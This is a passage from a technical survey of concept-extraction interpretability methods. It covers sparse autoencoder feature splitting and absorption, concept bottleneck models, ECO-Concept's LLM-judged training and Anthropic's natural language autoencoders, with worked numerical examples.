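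The strongest examples can also make a feature seem more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations, so they drew examples from eleven ranges of activation strength. When the Arabic feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were Arabic, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco. These weak responses affect the model's output less, but they show that a feature can be active when its concept is absent.

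A label can also be inaccurate because the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept. They tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in various languages, and the feature was strongly active each time.

The same method can label features in image networks. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on activations from two image networks for 909,873 CT and MRI images. A vision-language model described each feature from five of its twenty strongest images. A separate copy of the model, shown the same images, then had to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from one network and 70 of 100 from the other.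 These were the features that had looked most coherent beforehand. Because the test used the same images as the descriptions, it does not show whether the descriptions would fit new ones.

### Splitting

A feature in a smaller dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had a single feature for San Francisco, the 4-million one had two, and the 34-million one had eleven.

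Splitting can reveal distinctions that researchers didn't expect a model to make. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their smallest dictionary and three in their dictionary of 4,096 features. One of the three responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that they contained ordinary text.

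It can also make a dictionary tedious to read. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The SAE's penalty may be partly responsible. Suppose the network represents "the" as (1, 0) and "physics" as (0, 1), so that "the" in a physics text has the activation (1, 1). Rebuilding this activation from two separate features of length 1 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature for "the in physics", with direction (0.71, 0.71), rebuilds it equally well at strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the compound feature even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

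Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but suspect that the network really uses some of these compounds. If it represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could only add its predictions for words that tend to follow "the" to its predictions for words that tend to appear in physics. A compound lets it predict more precisely which nouns follow "the" in physics text.

Larger dictionaries also find concepts that smaller ones miss. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for earthquakes that matched none of the nearby features in the smallest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Templeton and colleagues roughly estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion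 tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but anyone interpreting the features has to notice the combination.

### Absorption

In the calculation about "the", suppose the dictionary contains both a general feature for "the", (1, 0), and the compound "the in physics". In a physics text, the compound reconstructs the whole activation, so the general feature stays at zero. The general feature's examples all contain "the", which makes "the" the natural label, but the feature doesn't activate on "the" in physics texts. Researchers call this absorption, because a specific feature has taken over some of the cases that the general feature would otherwise represent.

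The Arabic feature has such a gap. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature for Arabic script was active on exactly those five. Someone who used only the first feature to detect Arabic would miss them, and would be wrong to assume that text contains no Arabic wherever the feature is inactive.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the examples that activate a general feature most strongly look consistent, and they don't include the places where the feature should have been active but wasn't.

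### Features with no clear meaning

Researchers can't describe what some features represent. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated Bricken and colleagues' experiment on a similar model and found that many of the features were interpretable. But more than half of all the features were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features shared the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. The direction reappeared when Nanda trained with other random seeds, so it was probably a real property of the model, but Nanda couldn't work out what it meant. Training an SAE to avoid that direction produced a similar group of features along a new one.

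A feature can also be easy to understand but unhelpful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson describe many SAE features as "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations. To address this, they average the model's activations over a whole turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

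A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time using these features and 95% using ordinary features, which often contain exact words from the text. This preliminary experiment suggests that the level at which an SAE is applied to a model affects readability as much as the algorithm does.

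### Testing features against human concepts

Most of these judgements start with a feature and depend on whether someone can describe it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with concepts that people have already marked in pictures and tests whether the SAE has features for them. The concepts are the 312 attributes of the CUB bird photographs and the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on activations from two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

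The first test looks for features that are active in the same pictures where people marked the concept. Because a concept can be split across several features, the test can combine up to three. It picks the best match, sets aside the pictures it covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. The concept counts as present if any of the chosen features is active. This suits a concept that has split into several kinds, but not one that requires two features at once, such as "stripes" and "belly" for a striped belly. Larger dictionaries offer more chances of a lucky match, so the test subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

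A match can still be misleading. One feature matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its strongest examples, including one with no visible ball. For the second test, an image generator therefore edited photographs to make pairs that differed in one respect. For example, it changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted or removed an umbrella from a street. After checking the pairs, the researchers kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes.

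If an edit replaces "solid" with "spotted", the features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, over all pairs, in whether any matched feature is active. If the features for added attributes switch on in 60% of pairs and those for removed attributes switch off in 30%, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where objects only disappear.

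Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones on both tests. Three measures from earlier work were less reliable, and on one of them the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones.

The best dictionary size differed between the two tests. With TopK on CLIP's bird activations, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, matching kept improving or levelled off in larger dictionaries, while the response to edits fell beyond about 512 to 1,024 features for TopK and BatchTopK. The larger dictionaries contained features that correlated with a concept but did not respond properly to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes give the best balance.

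There were exceptions. JumpReLU was fairly stable, declining on the scenes only at 4,096 features. Matryoshka did best on the scenes at 2,048 features, though its scores were lower overall. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and Matryoshka's response to edits on the birds was best in the largest dictionaries.

This is some evidence against the argument that a dictionary should be much larger than the layer. CLIP's activations here have at least 768 numbers, and two of the SAE types did best on the birds with only 256 or 512 features. But CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs, and the researchers suspect that the larger dictionaries overfitted them. Distinctions that nobody labelled also don't count towards the score, and those are what a larger dictionary is most likely to add. The results are a good reason not to assume that a larger dictionary is better, but we can't infer much from them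 about the right dictionary size for a language model trained on billions of tokens.

The edits were also imperfect. A second check suggested that about 10% of the automatically accepted bird pairs were faulty. Features for attributes that were supposed to stay the same changed in about 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes.

Wesp and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in medical images, where the largest dictionaries, with 8,192 features, ranked best for both networks. They had far more images, which may have helped. But their coherence score averaged only the ten best features in each dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more features to choose from. The two results are compatible, because a large dictionary can contain more excellent features and still represent a given list of concepts less reliably.

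### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE begins training from random weights. If it uncovers the network's own concepts, the starting point shouldn't matter much.

Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random weights, trained an SAE on each, and looked for each feature's closest match in the other dictionary. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the neurons, and the Arabic feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91. They took this as evidence that the features were more than artefacts of the method. But half the features had no match better than 0.72, perhaps because the two dictionaries had split the same concepts differently.

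In a stricter test, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same network and data and changed only the random seed. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. SAEs trained with the older penalty on strength, which Bricken and colleagues used, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the list of features the network truly uses.

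Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an unlimited dictionary might return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries only summarise. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added new information, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary and found that the features in large dictionaries can often be broken down further. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The method doesn't supply a level of detail, so an analyst who wants readable concepts has to choose one.

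A single dictionary can still be readable despite this instability. But two people using different dictionaries could each explain the same prediction clearly, and neither would know which parts of their explanation depended on the random seed.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that makes dictionaries for image networks considerably more stable from one training run to the next. It requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to 1, whereas an ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including far from any activation the network has produced. A relaxed version, which lets the directions move slightly away from those averages, rebuilt activations about as well as the best ordinary SAEs.

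A dictionary can be stable and still merge concepts. If the pictures show only zebras on grass and empty meadows, every weighted average of their activations contains some grass. The strict version therefore can't produce a pure "stripes" direction, whatever the random seed.

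## Training the extractor against a reader

Researchers who use NMF and sparse autoencoders rely on mathematical rules that they hope will produce concepts people can understand, but they only learn whether the rules worked after training. Supporters of a third approach argue that this leaves too much to chance, and that researchers should measure readability during training and reward it.

An early experiment, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), gives this view some support. It used forward simulation to choose the model whose answers people could most easily predict. That model often did well on some standard proxy for readability, but which proxy varied by dataset. A fixed rule such as sparsity may therefore work for one task and fail on another.

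### ConceptExtract: a person chooses the examples

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that automatic clusters such as ACE's may not match human concepts, because pieces of photographs with similar activations can mean different things to a person. The paper's program, ConceptExtract, lets a person decide which pieces belong together.

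The program cuts photographs into pieces and arranges them on screen so that pieces with similar activations are close together. A user might notice that many pieces with orange and black stripes come from photographs the network got wrong. The user marks four or five pieces with stripes and the same number without, and the program trains a small network to recognise stripes from the activations, which takes about 50 seconds. The user then looks for pieces on which the small network is confident but wrong, labels a few of them, and trains it again. This is a form of active learning, which saves effort by labelling only the examples likely to improve a model most.

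Zhao and colleagues tested this on photographs of objects in the road, with 22 positive and 22 negative examples per concept, labelled over four rounds. They compared it with a standard method that selects for labelling the pieces on which the small network's predictions are least certain. The user's choices led to more accurate concepts, even with only eight positive and eight negative examples. For one category of object, about 80% of the 100 highest-scoring pieces were correct.

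However, labels can't add information that the network doesn't represent. The road network had learned to tell obstacles from road and background, but not one obstacle from another. With its activations, only about half of the 50 highest-scoring pieces for "dogs" were correct, compared with about 90% with activations from a general image classifier.

The concepts helped users find faults. One user noticed that the road network sometimes missed objects in the shade of trees, so they trained a "shadow" concept and used it to confirm that the network did worse on pictures with shadows. After Zhao and colleagues added artificial shadows to the training pictures, the network's overlap score for lost cargo rose from 50.6% to 53.1%.

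The method requires a person to notice and label each concept, so producing a whole dictionary would be slow. It also trains a detector for whatever concept the person has in mind, even if the network's answers don't depend on that concept. Zhao and colleagues therefore still use TCAV to find out which concepts matter.

### BotCL: consistent and distinct concepts

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, a concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts while it learns to classify pictures. No person takes part in the training. Each concept has a prototype, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The model compares the prototype with the activation at every position in a picture to map where the concept appears, then reduces the map to one number between 0 and 1. A linear layer predicts the class from these numbers alone.

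Two terms in the training loss are meant to make the concepts readable. The consistency term rewards a concept for picking out similar activations in different pictures. The distinctiveness term penalises two concepts for picking out activations that resemble each other.

For the bird photographs, Wang and colleagues showed each concept to 30 people, who chose phrases to describe the highlighted regions or said that none fitted. People found a suitable phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions the researchers marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose the same phrase 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the hand-marked regions. The model identified 74.0% of the birds, slightly more than an ordinary network (73.1%).

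Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness terms hardly affected accuracy on birds or everyday photographs. Wang and colleagues infer that many different sets of concepts can support about the same accuracy. This means that a designer can often choose a more readable set with little loss of accuracy, and that good accuracy is no evidence that a set of concepts is the only one, or the natural one, for the task.

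BotCL's terms are still indirect, because they compare activations rather than meanings. If the network represents two shapes in much the same way, one concept can cover both and count as consistent. This happened on the generated pictures of shapes that Yeh and colleagues had used, where one BotCL concept usually covered several shapes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists ambiguous meaning among the main weaknesses of concepts learned without labels. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found the concepts of a newer model of this kind more intuitive, but no reader takes part in its training either.

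### ECO-Concept: a language model as the reader

Asking people to judge every concept at every stage of training would be very expensive. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models can stand in for people and give a useful signal quickly and cheaply. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a text classifier called ECO-Concept.

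The classifier starts with RoBERTa, which turns each word of a text into a list of $D$ numbers. Above it are 20 concept slots, each with a prototype like BotCL's. If the rows of $X$ are the words and the rows of $C$ are the prototypes, the attention that each slot pays to each word is

$$A=\phi\!\left(\frac{(W_qC)(W_kX)^\top}{\sqrt D}\right).$$

$W_q$ and $W_k$ are trained weights that make words and prototypes comparable. The function $\phi$ divides a fixed amount of attention for each word among the slots and gives most slots none. The model then adds up the attention each slot $m$ has received, $t_m=\sum_l A_{m,l}$, and the final layer computes the class scores from these totals alone, as $Wt$.

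Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to classify, with consistency and distinctiveness terms similar to BotCL's. In the second, two language models check the slots:

1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts in which a slot's attention is highest, with the attention on each word. It either summarises what the highlighted words have in common, in ten words or fewer, or reports that it found no relation.
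2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and 100 other texts in which the slot is strongly active. It marks each word 1 if it fits the summary and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The gap between these marks and the slot's real attention becomes part of the training loss. If GPT-4o found no relation, all the marks are 0, which pushes the slot's attention towards zero.
4. After a round of training, GPT-4o summarises the slots again. Slots whose meaning hasn't changed stay fixed from then on, and the process repeats until every meaning is stable. In the experiments, this took no more than three rounds.

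The method resembles the simulation score, except that the result changes the concept instead of just grading it. The new term in the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{com}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m\cdot\frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{d}\big\|A_m(d)-S_m(d)\big\|^2,\qquad \beta_m=\bar t_m\sum_\omega|W_{m,\omega}| .$$

Here $M$ is the number of slots, $A_m(d)$ is slot $m$'s attention to the words of text $d$, $S_m(d)$ is the list of marks, and $n_m$ is the number of marked texts. The importance $\beta_m$ is the slot's average total, $\bar t_m$, times the combined size of its weights for all the classes $\omega$. The penalty for an unreadable slot is therefore larger if the classifier relies on it heavily.

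### One sentence, worked through

Suppose a beer review reads "Clear, golden, tastes flat", and the model has only two slots, which GPT-4o has summarised as "attractive appearance" and "disappointing taste". The numbers are invented.

| | Clear | golden | tastes | flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive appearance": attention | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "Attractive appearance": marks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
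| "Disappointing taste": attention | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "Disappointing taste": marks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

Suppose the weights for a positive review are 0.5 for appearance and −1 for taste, and the weights for a negative review are −0.5 and 1. The positive score is 0.5 × 2.4 − 1 × 1.6 = −0.4 and the negative score is 0.4, so the model classifies the review as negative.

The squared gap for the appearance slot is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.42, and most of it comes from "flat", which is wrongly assigned to this slot. The taste slot has the same gap because, with only two slots, whatever is added to one is taken from the other. If this sentence is the whole dataset, the importance is 2.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.4 for appearance and 1.6 × (1 + 1) = 3.2 for taste. The comprehensibility loss is the average of 2.4 × 0.42 and 3.2 × 0.42, or about 1.18.

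Training can reduce this loss by moving "flat" to the taste slot. If the attention on "flat" becomes 0.1 for appearance and 0.9 for taste, each gap falls to 0.07. The slot totals become 1.9 and 2.1, and the positive score falls from −0.4 to −1.15. The model now rates the review as more likely to be negative, so the reader's marks have changed both its concepts and how it classifies the text.

If GPT-4o had found no relation among the appearance slot's examples, every mark for that slot would be 0, and its gap would be 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 1.82. Training would then lower the slot's attention to all four words, and the taste slot would attend to them instead.

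### Results with people

Sun and colleagues trained ECO-Concept on seven datasets: reviews of restaurants, beers, hotels and films, news articles sorted by topic, real and fake news from Twitter, and citations in scientific papers. It was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, or slightly more accurate, on all seven. On beer reviews, for example, it was right 88.5% of the time and RoBERTa 88.2%.

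They compared its concepts with those of COCKATIEL, ProtoTEx (a classifier that compares each text with learned prototypes), and the extraction method that Yeh and colleagues published with ConceptSHAP. Each method returned 20 concepts. Each question in the intruder test had four examples, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Beer: concepts with a clear meaning | Beer: outsider found | Beer: model's answer predicted | News: model's answer predicted |
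|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 85% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| COCKATIEL | 55% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 20% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 35% | 48.3% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| No explanation | | | 80.8% | 70.8% |

The first column depends on a language model's judgement. Sun and colleagues evaluated every method with the same summary prompt that ECO-Concept was trained against, which gave ECO-Concept an advantage. The intruder test is better evidence because people took it. The scores for a single dataset are consistent with 60 answers per method, so ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL on beer comes to seven answers, which could be chance. But ECO-Concept did best on all seven datasets. When the datasets are pooled, people found its intruders about 81% of the time and COCKATIEL's about 73%, a difference that is unlikely to be chance.

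The 42 people who took the intruder test also rated ECO-Concept's concepts highest for clarity and comprehensibility. But such ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, one kind of explanation was among the best rated but did not clearly help people predict the model's answers.

Another 24 people tried to predict the models' answers. On beer reviews, ECO-Concept had 17 readable concepts and COCKATIEL had 11, yet the predictions were 98.3% correct for ECO-Concept and 96.7% for COCKATIEL. With three people answering for each of 20 reviews, that is 59 correct answers against 58. On the news articles, which left more room for improvement, there were 52 correct answers against 50.

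ProtoTEx's results are even harder to reconcile with the idea that readable concepts produced these scores. People who saw its explanations predicted 57 of 60 answers, even though only four of its 20 beer concepts had a clear meaning.

The design of the test probably explains this. People saw an explanation of the text they were judging, including how much each concept contributed to each class. They could work out the model's answer by checking which class had the larger contributions, without understanding any of the concepts. The models were wrong on 10 to 20% of the chosen reviews, so people could only reach 95% or more by predicting most of those errors, as we would expect if they were comparing contributions. A stricter test would let people study explanations of some texts and then predict the model's answers for new texts without explanations, as in the CRAFT experiment.

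### How much the reader added

ECO-Concept differs from COCKATIEL in many ways, so its better concepts may not be due to the language models. To isolate the language models' effect, Sun and colleagues took two copies of the model from the end of the first phase and trained them for the same number of further rounds, one with the comprehensibility loss and one without. The copy trained with the loss had the most readable concepts by their automatic measures, and its accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. Without the loss, further training sometimes made the concepts less readable. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because examples with different meanings can have similar activations, so pulling them closer together doesn't remove the ambiguity and may make it worse.

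The effect looks modest. One set of results appears to describe the model before the second phase, when 70% of its beer concepts already had a clear meaning. That figure then rose to 85%, but the other six datasets each gained either one readable concept out of 20 or none. Of the 140 concepts across all seven datasets, COCKATIEL had 70 that were readable, the model before the second phase had about 87, and the finished model had 95. If those results do describe the earlier model, about two thirds of the improvement over COCKATIEL came from the slots and BotCL's two terms, and one third from the reader.

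The human studies compared the finished model only with rival methods, not with the copy trained without the loss. They therefore support ECO-Concept as a whole, but provide no direct evidence that using a language model in training made its concepts easier for people to understand.

### Pleasing the judge

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become worse once it becomes a target. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) applies this to automatic descriptions of SAE features. Optimising descriptions to predict where a feature is active tends to produce broad phrases and grammatical categories, whether or not these identify the feature. ECO-Concept may be more exposed to this problem because its loss changes the concepts themselves. A slot for "positive words" is easy to summarise and mark consistently, so training could favour it over a more specific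 and informative one. The distinctiveness term partly counteracts this, but on beer reviews only 75% of the concepts were distinct, while 85% had a clear meaning.

The language models also receive only the texts in which a slot is most active. If the appearance slot responds slightly to thousands of unrelated words, or fails to respond to appearance in some reviews, these errors may never affect the loss. *FADE* (2025) found that a feature description in another system had a fairly high simulation-type score of 0.77, although the feature also responded to many other things. It warns that a system tuned only on such a score may produce poor descriptions.

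One could instead train the extractor on the outcome that matters, rewarding it when a language model uses its explanations to predict the classifier's answers correctly. Poché and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would work well. On film reviews, their language models gave the true label almost every time, whatever explanation they received, and telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. If the class names were hidden, an extractor trained this way could learn to reveal them, as the fake explanation did in their experiment.

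### The judge's habits

ECO-Concept is designed to eliminate slots that GPT-4o can't summarise in ten words. Some of these slots may be noise, but others may represent something useful that has no short name, or that an expert would recognise but a general-purpose language model wouldn't. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so it evidently didn't need these slots. But some of their information may have leaked into the remaining slots, which could carry it because their totals are graded numbers rather than yes-or-no values.

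Both judges also come from the same company and may share the same blind spots. Image models have a similar problem when a vision-language model supplies their concept labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) points out that the quality of the concepts depends strongly on that model's answers, which can be erratic.

Sun and colleagues checked their judges by asking 42 people how far they agreed with GPT-4o's summaries and 21 people how far they agreed with the marked words. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5 on every dataset, which makes gross errors unlikely. However, people may accept a plausible summary even if they would have written a different one, and the check covered only concepts that the language models had already helped to shape.

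### What the slots rest on

ECO-Concept has an advantage over methods that explain an existing network. Its final layer computes the class scores only from the slot totals, so there is no reconstruction error or unexplained remainder. If an explanation shows the appearance slot contributing 0.95 to the positive score, the classifier added exactly that amount. The ranking of the most important concepts also stayed much the same when Sun and colleagues replaced or misspelled 5% of the words in a text.

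This guarantee covers only the last step. RoBERTa's numbers for a word depend on the rest of the text, so the attention on "golden" could be higher in a review that is enthusiastic about the taste. The highlighted word would then suggest that the model is judging the colour, when part of the signal comes from elsewhere in the review. The comprehensibility loss discourages this where GPT-4o-mini marks the word, because the attention should then be close to 1 in every review, but it doesn't show how RoBERTa computed its numbers. The bird models in which a body concept responded to the head had the same weakness.

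ConRAT, an earlier text model from Antognini and Faltings's *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021), limits the problem by choosing one short run of consecutive words for each concept and predicting a review's rating from those words alone. A person can therefore see every word used in the final prediction. But the part of the model that chooses the words reads the whole review, so its choice can still carry hidden information. Antognini and Faltings also acknowledge that nothing stops the model from relying on accidental correlations.

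ECO-Concept replaces the original classifier, so it explains how the new classifier works and can't show why an existing model rejected a loan application. The evidence for it comes from sorting texts into a few classes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds readable concepts into models that write text, by making every output a linear function of concept activations. This structure doesn't ensure that the concepts are useful, so training also needs a loss based on labelled concepts. In *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a language model that had to choose each word through a layer of concepts performed worse overall than one without the layer. It often got the grammar right but had more trouble finding the exact word.

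*SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains the reader, a language model that describes SAE features, and leaves the features unchanged. The reader is rewarded when text generated from its description activates the feature, so a description that is too broad or wrong should score badly. Because only the reader adapts, features that are hard to put into words stay in the dictionary.

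## Having a language model describe activations in words

NMF and sparse autoencoders return concepts that someone still has to interpret and combine into one account. A fourth approach has a language model describe the activation in ordinary sentences.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues for describing activations in words mainly because anyone can read a sentence, while only trained researchers can interpret the output of earlier tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) adds that a dictionary of features can only express an interpretation as a weighted sum of its entries. Sentences can also state how ideas are related, so they can distinguish a Russian user writing in English from an English-speaking user asking about Russia. Features for "English", "Russian" and "user" might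 all be active in both cases.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?", and answers in words. It learns from examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an example in which a user tells an assistant to make its next reply a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes.

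A sparse concept decoder first reduces the activation to a few active concepts, then uses those to answer questions about it. This ties the answer to identifiable parts of the activation, although someone may also have to interpret the concepts.

Both kinds of model can only learn from cases where researchers already know what an activation contains, and they may do badly on unfamiliar ones. An oracle can also guess from the question. For example, if asked whether a model represents the user as Russian, it can give a plausible answer without using the activation much. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions, their oracles' scores rose or fell by about 10%. One oracle explained a reply about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. The very simple training recipe for these oracles probably made both problems worse.

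The post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle used a model's activations from just before its answer to predict whether the model would answer A or B. The oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs no questions or known answers. It uses two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the original's information.

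1. The target model, which researchers want to understand, processes a passage. They record its activation $h$ for one token at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer is a modified copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for an explanation of an activation, and contains $h$ in a place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description $z$, which consists of a few short snippets.
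3. The reconstructor is a second copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear formula turns its activation on the last token into an estimate $R(z)$ of the original.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h-R(z)\|^2\big].$$

Here $V(\cdot\mid h)$ is the verbalizer's probability distribution over descriptions of $h$. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has to be trained by reinforcement learning, because it affects the error only through its choice of words, which is discrete. In the versions for publicly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely.

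Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than returning the average every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If the squared distance between an activation and the average is typically 0.5, and the squared error of the reconstruction is typically 0.15, the score is $1-0.15/0.5=0.7$.

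### Why the text stays readable

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, so the two models could develop a code that only they can decode. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries, as a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most important for a language model's prediction of what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the reconstructed activations explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the originals. Reinforcement learning then raises this to between 0.6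 and 0.8.

To keep the verbalizer from abandoning plain English during this second stage, training also penalises it for drifting from its starting point, $V_0$. In simplified form, the verbalizer now minimises

$$\mathbb E\left[\|h-R(z)\|^2+\beta\,\log\frac{V(z\mid h)}{V_0(z\mid h)}\right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 0.01. Suppose a garbled description has an error of 0.15 and a logarithm of 20, while a fluent one has an error of 0.20 and a logarithm of 2. Adding $\beta$ times the logarithm to the error gives 0.35 for the garbled description and 0.22 for the fluent one, so training favours the fluent one.

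The penalty doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence in the style of the summaries is penalized as little as a true one. The summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model might be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases. The readability comes from outside the network under study, as it did when SAM supplied the outlines to HU-MCD.

The verbalizer could also score well by quoting the passage, which is readable but explains nothing. The training passages are longer than the descriptions, so it can't copy a whole passage, but copying part of one may be enough. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached a variance explained of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations of twelve tokens at once reached about 0.8. Quoting could therefore account for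 much of the score, though their standard NLA did little of it. The longest run of tokens its descriptions shared with the text averaged 2.8.

### What the descriptions can do

The NLA's descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed without the NLA by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

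They also tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by altering them before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. Shortening the descriptions to a few sentences caused a much larger drop, but it also removed information.

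The researchers ran five tests of whether the descriptions revealed facts that could be established in advance. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on a classification test. A language model given the original passage would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing stages of training than for showing that an NLA reveals something new.

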